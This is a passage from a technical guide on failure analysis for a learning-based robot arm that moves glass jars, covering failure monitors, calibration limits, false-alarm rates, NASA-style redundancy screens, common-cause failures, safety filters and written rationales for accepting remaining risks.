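Römer and colleagues suggest raising an alarm when either score crosses its threshold if a failure could endanger people. With the constant threshold they recommend for this, more than half the successful runs in their tests triggered an alarm. Requiring both scores to cross is more practical but can miss an error that the policy makes consistently. In the yellow-tape example, moving the strip by 5 cm hardly changes the image, and every proposal may open the gripper at the same wrong moment, so both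 scores could stay low while the jar falls.

### Accuracy on unseen tasks

Detecting failures is harder on tasks absent from a monitor's training and calibration data. *SAFE* measures accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a failed run gets a higher score than a successful one. Random guessing scores 50%. The table shows averages over four simulated tests with VLAs.

| Monitor | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
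|---|---|---|
| *SAFE*, simple network | 81.4% | 78.0% |
| *SAFE*, network with memory | 82.3% | 77.0% |
| logpZO, from Xu and colleagues | 79.7% | 71.0% |

SAFE's classifiers did better in the comparison on unseen tasks, but SAFE had to adapt logpZO, which Xu and colleagues designed for policies that do one task. The adapted version reads a VLA's internal features and learns from failures as well as successes. On a real arm with 13 tasks, no monitor scored above 64% on the three unseen tasks. A monitor with that score would often rank a successful run as more dangerous than a failed one.

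A monitor can also score well in an evaluation just by measuring time. In some simulators, a successful run ends when the robot finishes, while a failed run continues to the time limit. A monitor that only counted seconds would separate the two perfectly. *SAFE* avoided this by cutting all runs of a task to the same length for the comparison above. Römer and colleagues found a similar problem with monitors that add up scores over the whole run. These monitors detect many failures late, and only because failed runs last longer.

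Work from 2026 focuses more on timing and changed conditions. *FailureSpot* (2026) compares average alarm times with average failure times on seven unseen tasks. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) proposes a measure that gives higher scores for earlier and more accurate detection, and *SAFECAST* (2026) studies training and calibration with deliberately altered scenes.

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) count an alarm as a detection only if it comes no later than the failure. They train a classifier on the part of each failed run before the failure, because later images show a run that has already failed rather than one that is about to. They calibrate the classifier on both successes and failures to limit false alarms and ensure a minimum rate of early detection.

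On familiar tasks, both targets held whenever the calibration certified a threshold. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm target held in 40% to 86% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for other methods. At 40%, the guarantee failed more often than it held. The paper's abstract gives the 86% figure for missed failures as well, but its list of contributions gives it only for false alarms.

Podolinsky and colleagues place the failure at the first obvious mistake, or when progress stalls so badly that someone needs to intervene. Detection at that point may still be too late for the worksheet. If the gripper releases a jar 90 cm above the floor, the jar lands about 0.43 s later, and stopping the arm does not prevent the fall. An alarm at the moment of release would count as a detection in their test but would not protect the worker's foot.

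### What a calibration guarantee covers

FIPER's guarantee limits the probability of a false alarm in a new successful run under the same conditions as the calibration runs. It does not cover how many failures the monitor detects or how early. The limit also holds only on average over all the sets of calibration runs the team might have collected. With 50 runs and the threshold at the 46th value, about 11% of such sets would produce a monitor with a true false-alarm rate above 15%.

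Any of the following can void the guarantee:

- The robot gets a new task, or its jars, lighting or camera position change.
- The developer retrains the policy, which changes the scores.
- The team calibrates on the runs it used to train the monitor.
- All the calibration runs come from one afternoon, although the robot works through the year.
- Someone adjusts the threshold after seeing the test results.

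*SAFE* calibrated its detector on seen tasks and tested it on unseen ones. The false-alarm rate exceeded the intended limit on three of five benchmarks. The team should therefore recalibrate after each change and check the result on new runs.

A guarantee of early detection, like the one from Podolinsky and colleagues, is also limited to the mixture of failures in the calibration set. If 90 of 100 failures are empty grasps and the other ten are dropped jars, a monitor can detect 90% of failures while missing every dropped jar.

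### False alarms over a shift

A low false-alarm rate per cycle can still produce many false alarms in a day. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1% of the arm's 600 cycles in a shift fail, and the monitor detects 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of successful cycles. On average, it would detect about 5 of the 6 failures and raise about 30 false alarms per shift.

true alarms: 600 × 0.01 × 0.90 = 5.4

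false alarms: 600 × 0.99 × 0.05 = 29.7

Only about 15% of the alarms are true, so a worker who repeatedly checks the arm and finds nothing wrong may learn to ignore them. An automatic stop does not depend on the worker's attention, but 30 unnecessary stops per shift give the site a reason to raise the threshold or switch the monitor off.

A more reliable policy raises the share of alarms that are false. If only 0.1% of cycles fail, there are still about 30 false alarms per shift but only one true alarm every two shifts, so fewer than 2% of alarms are true. At the original failure rate, the team would have to cut false alarms to 0.9% of successful cycles for half the alarms to be true. Conformal calibration needs at least 109 successful runs to support that limit.

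At FIPER's main reported rates, the same shift would bring about five true alarms and 208 false ones. The actual number of false alarms might be lower, because the tests deliberately included difficult conditions. The team should measure the false-alarm rate during ordinary shifts before relying on anyone to respond to the alarms.

### Scoring a row

The team now enters the results in the worksheet. Suppose the monitor detected 45 of 50 failures in testing, but none of the 50 was an early release of a jar. The table shows entries for four rows, using invented evidence.

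| Failure mode | Monitor | Evidence | Detection entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper keeps pushing down after the wrist image freezes | Check for repeated frames | Stopped the arm in time in 20 of 20 staged faults | At least 86% in time |
| Arm does not stop for a hand in the crate | Classifier on internal features | Arm needs 0.41 m to stop and has 0.4 m | No credit |
| Gripper opens before the jar's whole base is over the shelf | Same classifier | Detected 90% of failures overall, but no early releases in the test | No credit until tested |
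| Arm takes a jar other than the one in the instruction | Second vision-language model | Finds the error in the recording afterwards | No credit for prevention |

The 86% is the lower limit at 95% confidence after 20 successes in 20 trials. On the 1-to-10 detection scale, each "no credit" entry gets a 10, the worst rating. The analyst should not use the monitor's average to give the early release a better rating, since the monitor could miss every early release.

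To replace that entry, the team can move the tape, use plastic jars and run the arm until it has released 20 jars too soon. Suppose the arm needs 0.1 s (also an invented figure) to respond to an alarm by keeping its fingers closed. An alarm then counts as timely only if it comes at least 0.1 s before the release would happen. If 18 of the 20 alarms are timely, the lower limit on the share of timely alarms is 72%, so the team should assume that up to 28% of these releases would still happen.

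That result applies only to early releases caused by the tape. Glare or an unidentified cause could produce the same movement with different scores, so the entry should read "at least 72% in time when the tape has moved; no credit for other causes".

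## Justifying redundancy

Up to 28% of the early releases caused by the moved tape could still get past the jar-moving arm's monitor. A team might respond by adding a second safeguard, or a second policy to check the first. Redundancy means having more than one way to perform a function. It reduces risk only if the backup works in the situations where the first item fails, and the analyst must show this before crediting the backup in the worksheet.

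### Kinds of redundancy

NASA's *Standard for Performing a Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, a draft from Goddard Space Flight Center, defines like redundancy as identical items performing the same function, and unlike redundancy as non-identical items performing the same function. Relays K1 and K2 are like redundancy if they are the same model. If an engineer replaced K2 with a solid-state switch, the pair would be unlike redundancy. The draft also lists functional redundancy, next to "operational workarounds", but does not define it. The term usually means that something with a different job can produce the same result. For example, the worker could stop the arm by unplugging it.

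A backup can also protect against one type of failure and not another. *Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems* (Hodson, Loveless and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes availability, the ability to keep providing a service, from integrity, the ability to ensure that the service is either correct or detectably wrong. A spare computer that takes over after a crash improves availability. It stays idle if the policy steers the gripper into a hand, because no computer has crashed. Hodson and colleagues warn that designers may consider only the loss of a function and overlook the more dangerous case where the system does something it should not. For the example robot, that mistake would leave most of the policy's rows out of the analysis.

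### NASA's three screens

NASA assigns criticality 1 to a single failure that could kill someone, and Goddard's draft also counts serious injury. Criticality 1R is for redundant items that could have the same effect if they all failed. Welded contacts on K1 would be 1R, because the arm can still stop as long as K2 works.

On the Shuttle, analysts put each 1R item through three screens:

- **Screen A:** Can the ground crew check the redundant items between flights?
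- **Screen B:** Would the flight crew readily detect the loss of one of them?
- **Screen C:** Could a single credible event, such as contamination or an explosion, remove them all?

An item passed if the answers were yes, yes and no. It could then stay off the critical items list, so nobody had to write a justification for keeping it in the design. Traves (1986), in *Independent Orbiter Assessment FMEA/CIL Instructions and Ground Rules*, objected to this exemption and to the wording of all three screens. An item could pass screen A if it was "capable of checkout", even if nobody ever checked it. For screen B, Traves wanted detection to come early enough for someone to act. The contractor also told analysts to ignore fire in screen C, although fire can destroy two neighbouring items as easily as an explosion can.

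The rules exempted standby backups, which operate only when needed, from screen B. Traves recommended that these backups fail the screen unless the crew tested them regularly in flight. The same concern applies to robots, because many of their safeguards go unused for months and could develop what Hodson and colleagues call a latent fault, a fault that has not yet caused a failure.

Analysts also disagreed about which failures the crew had to be able to detect. NASA's *Independent Orbiter Assessment CIL Issues Resolution Report* (1988) describes a pair of helium valves in the Shuttle's thruster system. They had passed screen B because a display would show the crew that a valve had stuck open, but the crew could not see whether the regulator backing up the valves had failed. The reviewers withdrew their formal objection because the ground rules applied the screen to the valves alone, but they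 still recommended that the valves fail it. Their recommendation is the safer practice for the example robot, because the worker may notice a wrong movement by the policy but would not see that the safeguard behind it had failed.

Even a working backup may be too poor to count as redundancy. NASA's *Identification, Control, and Management of Critical Items Lists* (1995) gives an example from the Shuttle's redesigned solid rocket motor. Two nozzle joints each had a primary and a secondary sealing surface, so analysts had rated them 1R. Technicians had to repair defects as small as 3 thousandths of an inch on the primary surface, but the specification allowed defects of up to 50 thousandths on the secondary one. Reviewers who noticed this concluded that the joints were really criticality 1.

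### Three designs for the example robot

A team can use the screens to compare three ways of protecting a hand in the crate. The first design runs two copies of the policy on separate computers. The second runs two differently trained policies and stops the arm if their outputs disagree. The third keeps one policy and adds a light curtain, a row of light beams on the worker's side of the crate. Breaking a beam cuts the motor power through K1 and K2.

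| Design | A: checked beforehand? | B: loss noticed in use? | C: safe from a single cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one policy | Yes for the computers, if staff compare outputs on stored images; no for errors in the weights | Yes for a crashed computer; no for a wrong movement | No: both have the same weights and see the same images |
| Two differently trained policies | Only for errors that the test scenes provoke | Only sometimes: both may be wrong together | Not until tests show it: they share cameras and perhaps demonstrations and a pretrained model |
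| Policy and light curtain | Yes, if staff break a beam with a rod before each shift | Yes, if the curtain tests itself and stops the arm when it finds a fault | Yes, if the curtain has its own sensors, wiring and processor |

Hodson and colleagues define a common cause failure as one in which a single event, a design defect or another breach of independence disables several separate units. The two computers in the first design may have separate power supplies and look independent in a drawing, but they run the same policy weights, so a defect in the weights can affect both. If the policy chooses its actions partly at random and the copies use different seeds, one copy may be right when the other is wrong. This helps in scenes where the policy errs occasionally, but not where it errs almost every time.

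In the second design, the two policies can disagree even when both movements are fine. A strict comparison would stop the arm unnecessarily, while a loose one would miss real errors. The comparison also does not show which policy is right. The team could add a third policy and take a majority vote, but two policies with the same weakness would outvote the correct one.

The light curtain passes all three screens only for this failure mode. It doesn't protect the worker's foot from a falling jar, so the analyst has to repeat the screens for every row. The curtain also has to be far enough from the crate for the arm to stop before the hand arrives.

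The stop button is a weak backup to the policy because it relies on the worker noticing the error in time. NASA is stricter about crewed spacecraft, where, according to Hodson and colleagues, emergency systems such as launch abort cannot count towards its failure tolerance requirements.

### How often two channels fail together

Suppose two channels each fail in 1% of situations. If the failures are independent, both fail in 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000 situations. But some situations may be hard for both. If all the failures fall in the same tenth of situations, each channel fails 10% of the time there and never anywhere else. Even if their failures are independent within the hard tenth, the chance that both fail is

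0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 1 in 1,000, ten times the first estimate. Neither channel has become less reliable, and no fault has spread from one to the other.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published the general result for software in 1985. They let θ(x) be the probability that a program fails on input x, where the program comes at random from all those that developers might have written. If p is the average of θ over all inputs, the chance that two separately developed programs both fail is

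P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

The variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. In the example it is 0.0009, which adds to the 0.0001 for independent failures. The variance can't be negative, so under this model separately developed programs fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to channels built by different methods, with difficulty functions θ₁ and θ₂. The extra term is then the covariance of the two functions, which can be zero or negative. If the light curtain has trouble with dust and the policy has trouble with unfamiliar jars, few situations may be hard for both. This is the mathematical argument for preferring a different kind of safeguard, but it holds only if the safeguard's weaknesses differ from the policy's. Strong sunlight, for example, might affect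 both the camera and a badly chosen curtain.

Hardware engineers commonly use the beta-factor method instead. They assume that a share β of each channel's failures comes from causes that disable both:

P(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

If p is 1% and β is 10%, the result is 0.00108, close to the figure for the hard tenth. The table compares the assumptions.

| Assumption about two channels that each fail 1% of the time | Chance that both fail |
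|---|---|
| Independent failures | 1 in 10,000 |
| All failures in the same hard tenth | 1 in 1,000 |
| Beta factor of 10% | About 1 in 930 |
| Identical channels that always fail together | 1 in 100 |

The method also changes the earlier fault tree, which treated the two relays as independent and put the chance that both stick at 0.25 in a trillion. ISO 13849-1 has a checklist of measures against common-cause failures, such as separate wiring and different technologies. A design that scores at least 65 of the 100 points can use a β of 2%. The chance that both relays stick is then 10 in a billion, about 40,000 times the earlier figure. This is still negligible compared with the 50% chance that the worker presses the button too late, but it shows that assuming independence can badly underestimate the chance that both relays fail.

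Analysts estimate β for hardware from checklists and experience with similar equipment. No comparable checklist exists for two learned policies, so an analyst who assumes a β of 2% for them because that is the value used for the relays has no evidence for it.

### Twenty-seven programs and many models

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in 1986. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified missile-defence program, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

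Each program was reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

Adding a second program still reduced failures by a factor of about 50. Calculated from the published counts, the average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and the average pair failed together on about 13. If the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been almost 2,000. The programmers were students and the problem was unusual, so the factor of 50 does not carry over to other software. The experiment is much stronger evidence against assuming independence without testing it.

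Learned models can share errors for even more reasons, because they may have the same training data and architecture as well as the same task. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

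These studies tested question answering, and the 60% describes how models err when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Evidence on robots points the same way, though nobody collected it for this purpose. In Suh and colleagues' simulations, VLAs from two companies failed every time the wrist image froze at the start. The ten policies Fei and colleagues tested lost the most performance, on average, when the camera viewpoint or starting pose changed. The same conditions were hard for many policies, which is the situation Eckhardt and Lee described.

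### Measuring coincident failures

The team has to run two policies in the same scenes to measure how often they fail together, because separate success rates don't show this. In this invented example, policies A and B both run in the same 400 scenes, drawn from the operating conditions in realistic proportions.

| | B fails | B succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fails | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| A succeeds | 15 | 365 | 380 |
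| Total | 24 | 376 | 400 |

A fails in 5% of scenes and B in 6%, so if their failures were independent, the team would expect 1.2 joint failures, but it saw nine. B's failure rate in the scenes where A failed is more useful for the worksheet. B failed in 9 of those 20 scenes, or 45%. With so few failures, the 95% interval runs from about 23% to 68%, so a cautious analyst would assume that B fails in up to 68% of the scenes where A fails.

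Even if B had succeeded in all 20 scenes where A failed, it could still fail in up to 14% of such scenes, by the same calculation that gives the limit after 20 trials without a failure. Most of the 400 scenes don't affect this limit, because A succeeds in them. The team can save effort by running A first on a large random set and then running B only in the scenes where A failed.

In this test, "failure" should mean the dangerous movement in the row, not an unfinished task, since two policies can both miss a jar harmlessly. If the policies act partly at random, each scene needs several runs with different seeds. If B is supposed to take over partway through a task, the test should start B from the positions in which A leaves the arm, because a policy that works well from the usual starting position may do badly with a crooked jar already in the gripper.

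The nine joint failures are also worth watching individually. If seven involve glare, fitting a blind would do more good than training a third policy.

### A simple backup for a complex controller

In run-time assurance, a complex controller normally runs the system, and a simple monitor switches control to a thoroughly checked backup when the system approaches a limit. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a well-known form, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. The safety argument depends on the monitor and the backup, which are small enough to verify, so engineers do not have to prove that the complex controller is correct.

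The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. Suppose, using invented figures, that it checks the arm's position every 0.05 s and the backup slows the arm at 2 m/s². An arm moving at 0.5 m/s then needs 8.75 cm to stop, by the same stopping-distance calculation as for the alarm. To keep the gripper 10 cm from a stationary hand, the backup must therefore take over when the gripper is at least 18.75 cm away.

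*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways to intervene. A switching design carries out a planned safety manoeuvre and then returns control. A latched design keeps the backup in control until the system meets a stated condition. A filtering design changes the controller's command only as much as necessary.

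Many filters use a control barrier function, h, which is positive when the system is safe and zero at the limit. For the arm, h could be the distance between gripper and hand minus 10 cm. The filter chooses the command closest to the policy's own that satisfies

dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

where dh/dt is how fast h changes and α is a positive constant. With α at 2 per second, the gripper may approach a stationary hand at up to 40 cm/s when h is 20 cm, at 10 cm/s when h is 5 cm, and not at all when h is zero. The arm therefore slows down gradually instead of stopping suddenly at the limit.

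A larger α lets the arm move fast for longer but requires harder braking. An arm approaching at speed v has to decelerate at αv to follow the formula. At 0.5 m/s, an α of 2 per second requires 1 m/s², which the example arm can manage, but an α of 10 per second requires 5 m/s², which is beyond its limit. Hobbs and colleagues similarly point out that a plane can be outside the minimum separation and still be closing too fast to avoid crossing it, so a filter has to keep the plane within a smaller region than the one where the separation rule currently holds.

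### What a filter achieved on a VLA

In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) added a filter of this kind to π₀.₅ without retraining the policy. At the start of a task, a vision-language model names the object to avoid, a detector finds it, and a depth camera supplies its shape. The filter encloses the object in an ellipsoid and encloses parts of the gripper, wrist and forearm in five more. It then corrects each command to keep the arm's ellipsoids away from the object's, and updates the object's position every five steps.

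The table gives averages over six simulated conditions, five with a moving object and one with a stationary object. The first measure counts any run in which the object moved more than 1 mm from where it should have been.

| Result | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Object disturbed | 65.6% | 27.3% |
| Robot touched the object | 53.9% | 13.2% |
| Task completed | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| Task completed without disturbing the object | 29.4% | 50.4% |

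With the filter, contacts on a real arm fell from 11 of 16 runs to 3 of 16, while completed tasks fell from 13 to 11. The filter very probably helped, but 3 in 16 is compatible with a true contact rate between about 4% and 46%. The objects in these runs were bottles and boxes, and even a 4% rate would be far too high for a safeguard protecting a person's hand.

The mathematics guarantees safety only if the object stays still, the program knows the geometry exactly, the arm starts in a safe position and a safe command always exists. Agarwal states that the real system does not meet these conditions, and reports the reduction in collisions as an experimental result. Some of the gaps are specific enough to become rows in a worksheet:

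- The elbow and upper arm have no ellipsoid, so they can hit the object without any correction.
- In 6 of 624 simulated runs, the vision-language model gave the wrong name and the filter protected a different object.
- If no command satisfies all the limits, the program sends the policy's original command to the arm.

The last gap is the easiest to fix and perhaps the most serious. In that case, the program should stop the arm or switch to another checked backup, because the policy's command has just failed the safety check.

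Better sensing would not prevent every failure. In the condition where the object moved 30 cm away, the arm disturbed it in 22.4% of runs. When the simulator gave the filter the object's exact shape and movement, the arm still disturbed it in 18.4% of runs.

The hardware tests also show why a filter needs NASA's third screen. One external camera supplied images to both the policy and the filter. If that camera froze, the policy would act on an old image while the filter tracked the object's old position. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), as Agarwal describes it, links the filter even more closely to the policy by using the policy's attention, its internal weighting of parts of the image, to decide where the limits should go. This saves computing, but if the policy overlooks a hand, the filter may miss it too.

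### STPA of a filtered aircraft controller

Hobbs and colleagues applied STPA to a filtered neural network before anyone built it. In their hypothetical flight test, the network flies an aircraft into formation with another aircraft that has a human pilot. The test has three layers of protection. A filter keeps the aircraft apart and inside the permitted airspace. An envelope monitor hands control to a safety pilot if variables such as speed or bank angle exceed their limits. The safety pilot can also take over at any time.

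The team lists six hazards and 14 "common cause scenarios", including loss of satellite positioning, loss of other sensing and a distracted pilot. The name can mislead, because a scenario only has to contribute to a hazard to be listed. Flying through another aircraft's jet wash is listed, for example, even though it may not disable any safeguard. To find common causes in NASA's sense, an analyst has to go through the list again and work out which layers each scenario would remove.

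For example, the filter calculates the separation and the airspace boundary from the aircraft's satellite positions. If the network uses the same positions, one dropout could cause errors in both the network and the filter, even though the filter is otherwise separate. The safety pilot is a better backup in this case because the test takes place in daylight and clear weather, so the pilot can see the other aircraft.

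But the pilot can lose consciousness in a violent manoeuvre, and an excessively aggressive manoeuvre is one of the six hazards. The failure could therefore disable the last safeguard. The same thing can happen in the packing room if the gripper traps one of the worker's hands and the other cannot reach the stop button.

### Limits that a safeguard cannot sense

A filter can enforce a limit only on something it can measure. The table lists the example robot's limits from easiest to hardest to enforce.

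| Limit | What the safeguard has to know | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper stays below 0.25 m/s | Speed of the gripper | Joint sensors |
| Arm stops when a hand enters the crate | Whether something has crossed the edge | Light curtain |
| Gripper stays closed until the jar's base is over the shelf | Position of the jar and the shelf | Joint sensors, if the shelf is fixed and the jar has not slipped |
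| Arm leaves cracked jars in the crate | Whether the glass has a crack | Camera and another learned model |

An engineer can check the whole safeguard for the first limit by conventional means. The safeguard for the last limit, however, depends on a learned model that may miss the same faint crack as the policy, and applying a formula to that model's output does not make its assessment of the jar more reliable.

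The third limit shows how a team can sometimes replace a hard measurement with an easier one. The shelf is bolted to the wall, and the jar's base extends 3 cm from its centre. The ordinary controller can keep the gripper closed unless the joint sensors show that it is at least 5 cm behind the shelf's edge (an invented margin). This lock would stop the early releases caused by the moved tape, including those the monitor misses, and would work equally well for releases caused by glare or something unidentified. It would fail if someone moved the shelf or the jar hung crooked in the gripper by more than 2 cm.

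The lock would also create a new failure mode, because the gripper might not open when a finger is caught between it and a jar. The lock therefore needs a manual release, which needs its own row. Goddard's draft has a category, 1S, for a safety or monitoring system whose failure could leave a dangerous condition undetected or uncontrolled. A broken lock would belong in 1S even though the arm would still work normally.

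### When stopping is dangerous

All these safeguards depend on having a safe state to put the robot in. For the example robot, this is usually a stationary arm with its motor power off and its brakes on. A gripper that opens without power will drop the jar, so a spring should hold it closed. The brakes must also have a release that works without power, in case the arm stops with someone's hand trapped.

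A two-legged robot has no such state while it is standing. David Brandt, chief technology officer of the robot-arm maker Universal Robots, points out in *Dynamische Roboter und funktionale Sicherheit* that a humanoid needs active control to stay upright, so a power cut, a defect or a software error can make it fall. Brandt's company sells a competing kind of machine, but the mechanics are not in dispute. An 80 kg robot whose centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor (an illustrative height) can lose about 700 joules in a fall, about 80 times as much as the falling jar.

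In a Mint report on humanoid safety, the founder of Neura Robotics says that its 80 kg humanoid will try to regain its balance after a fault such as an unresponsive knee, and will collapse onto itself like an imploding building if it can't. This would reduce the area in which the robot could hit someone, but not the energy of the fall. Collapsing this way may also require working motors and sensors in the other joints, which would fail in a total loss of power. Mint gives no test results for the design.

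Dexmate uses a wheeled base instead of legs and puts the battery and electronics in it. Its co-founder says that the robot "will not fall". A low, wide base makes a stationary robot stable without power, but the claim holds only within limits on load, reach, slope and braking. For example, a heavy box at the end of a long arm moves the centre of mass towards the edge of the base.

Nvidia has announced a safety system for humanoids that stops the robot when conditions are unsafe. An Nvidia director told Mint that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to communicate often. Hobbs and colleagues instead call for run-time assurance that is completely independent of the main controller. The two can be compatible if the safety system only receives information and can act without it, but an analyst would need to see the design to know. A stop command also doesn't specify how a biped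 should stop. If the robot has to keep balancing, then the balance controller, its sensors and its power supply all become part of the safeguard, and each has to pass the three screens.

A committee of the International Organization for Standardization is examining what happens when a humanoid loses stability, and expects to publish a standard by mid-2028. Until then, the simplest protection is to keep people at a distance. Agility's humanoids work inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory. If the cage is strong enough and far enough from the robot, it protects people outside even when the robot loses power and balance at once.

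## Writing the rationale for accepting a remaining failure mode

Some critical failures will remain possible whatever safeguards a team chooses for the jar-moving arm. A light curtain can stop the arm when a hand reaches into the crate, but the curtain can fail, and the policy may not stop the arm on its own. Someone has to decide whether to run the arm anyway and write down the reasons, which form the acceptance rationale. NASA calls this a retention rationale.

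### What the critical items list asks for

NASA puts a failure mode on its critical items list if it could cause the loss of life, the vehicle or the mission. Its general policy is to eliminate single points of failure through design, and it keeps one only when technical, operational or cost constraints prevent that. An engineer then has to describe the margins, tests and inspections that will "ensure that the critical item of hardware will not fail" in that mode.

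Nobody can honestly write that a learned policy will never fail in a given way. In the rationale for a policy's row, the analyst therefore has to acknowledge that the failure may happen, and argue that something else will usually prevent the harm and that the remaining rate is low enough to accept.

NASA recommends starting the list before the design is frozen, so that a draft rationale can serve as a plan for tests and inspections. Starting early matters even more for a learned policy, because a team that writes the rationale last will tend to use whatever results it already has, and most of those will be success rates.

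### Evidence for the five parts

NASA's rationale has five parts: design, testing, inspection, failure history and operational use.

The design part lists features or margins that make the failure unlikely. For relay K1, these could include contacts rated for four times the current they carry. For the policy, the useful features are mostly outside the network, such as the speed limit in the motor controller. Training choices count if an experiment has shown their effect, as with the 60 demonstrations that removed the tape error. The number of weights, the size of the pretraining set and a penalty for dropped jars don't count, because they only describe what went into the policy. The policy also has no equivalent of a margin, because a policy that works with the camera turned by 4° may not work with it turned by 2°, whereas a bracket that holds 40 kg will also hold 10 kg.

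Test evidence for hardware comes from certification tests on the type and acceptance tests on each unit, because units of the same type can vary in quality. Copies of a policy are identical, so one set of trials can cover them all, but each site still needs an acceptance test because its cameras, light and shelf differ. Trials count as evidence if they stage the named failure mode, use the installed weights and support an upper limit on the failure rate. A high benchmark score is not enough, because it may include runs that finished the task dangerously. Accelerated ageing tests have no equivalent for policies, since running a policy in a hot chamber for a month would not reveal its errors.

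Inspection is the hardest part to fill in. A technician can measure the gap between K1's contacts and compare it with a drawing. An inspector with the policy file can read its weights just as precisely, but has no drawing that gives their correct values, and so would not recognise a defect. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, lists the lack of a specification written in advance among the problems of verifying such systems.

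Interpretability tools try to find meaning in a network's internal numbers, which can look like inspection. A probe, a small classifier that reads those numbers, might show that the network detects a hand in the crate, but not that the policy uses this information to stop. An engineer could suppress the relevant numbers and see whether the arm still stops. That gives better evidence, but it is a test rather than an inspection, and it covers only the scenes the engineer tried.

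Formal verification would come closer to inspection, because a proof covers every input in a stated range. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 artificial neurons and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. Later tools handle larger networks, but size is still an obstacle, and so is specifying the inputs. Engineers can state a range of distances, but they have no formula that picks out every image showing a hand in a crate.

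The team can still inspect the things around the weights. A hash, a short code calculated from a file, shows whether the robot is running the approved version. The team can also check the demonstrations for a tape strip that never moves and review the training process against its own failure analysis. The inspection entry should list these checks and state that nobody has inspected the behaviour encoded in the weights.

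A failure history should show that the team has removed the causes of earlier failures. For a policy, it has to include the version, the conditions and the number of cycles. "No injuries in six months" includes none of these, and it would be true even if the arm had been switched off for five of those months. Failures of earlier versions belong in the history as tests to repeat, but an earlier version's clean record does not count as evidence for the current one. NASA also uses the history to look for trends. A policy does not wear out, so if an unchanged policy starts failing more often, something in the room or the hardware has changed.

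Operational use covers what people do to prevent the failure or limit its effect, such as flight rules, emergency stops and crew training. On the arm, a test of the light curtain before each shift counts if the arm will not start without it. A sign telling workers to keep their hands out of the crate is weak evidence, because the row exists because they reach in. Adding "stop if you see a hand" to the VLA's instruction may look like a procedure, but it only changes the model's input. In Fei and colleagues' tests, one VLA did about as well on one group of tasks without an instruction as with one. NASA also lists unplanned maintenance in flight, which has no counterpart here because a worker can't repair weights during a shift and can only stop the arm or have someone reinstall an earlier version.

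### A weak rationale and a sound one

Both rationales below concern the row "Arm does not stop for a hand in the crate", and all their details are invented. The weak one reads:

> The policy learned from a large, varied dataset and completes 97% of its tasks. We saw no collisions in testing. An AI monitor supervises the arm, workers know to keep clear, and a stop button is within reach. The remaining risk is low.

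The sound one fills in a form.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | Arm does not stop within 0.5 s of a hand entering the crate |
| Effect | Gripper crushes the hand against a jar (critical) |
| Operating conditions | Policy version 14; one worker; glass jars 12 to 18 cm tall; crate in its floor bracket |
| Design | Light curtain cuts motor power through K1 and K2. Fixed guards close the other sides of the crate. The curtain is 70 cm from the nearest point the gripper can reach in the crate |
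| Test | Curtain stopped the arm in 30 of 30 trials, within 0.28 s each time. Policy alone stopped in 60 of 60 trials with a dummy hand; no credit taken |
| Inspection | Curtain shares no sensor, wiring or processor with the policy. Weights file matches version 14. Behaviour encoded in the weights not inspected |
| Failure history | 68 shifts: curtain tripped 131 times and stopped the arm every time. One guard found loose and refitted with locking bolts |
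| Operational use | Worker breaks a beam with a rod before each shift. Restart button is outside the curtain, in view of the crate |
| Remaining rate | At most one unprotected reach in about 62,500 shifts |
| Not covered | Someone restarts the arm while another person's hand is in the crate |
| Accepted by | Helen Price, operations director |
| Expires | 31 March 2027, or earlier on any change listed in the rationale |

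The weak version doesn't name the failure mode, so a reader can't tell whether any test included a hand in the crate. It would still look valid after the site moved the crate or replaced the policy. Neither the monitor nor the stop button it cites passes the redundancy screens for this row, so neither counts as a backup. The rationale also gives no rate, doesn't name who accepted the risk, and lets the acceptance run indefinitely.

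In the sound version, a hand moving at 2 m/s covers 56 cm in the 0.28 s the arm takes to stop, so a curtain 70 cm away leaves 14 cm to spare. The remaining rate depends on the stop function meeting performance level d, which means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. The chance that it fails during an eight-hour shift is therefore at most 8 in a million. With two reaches per shift, the expected number of unprotected reaches is at most 16 per million shifts, or one per 62,500 shifts. This assumes the rod test would reveal any dangerous fault, so someone has to check that too.

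The calculated rate would be the same even if the policy never stopped for hands. Retraining therefore weakens this rationale much less than it would weaken one based on the 60 clean trials, which would lose its main evidence. A team can't always write a rationale that doesn't depend on a learned model. In the row about cracked jars, the only available safeguard is another learned model, so the rationale has to rest on test results for specific versions of both the policy and that model.

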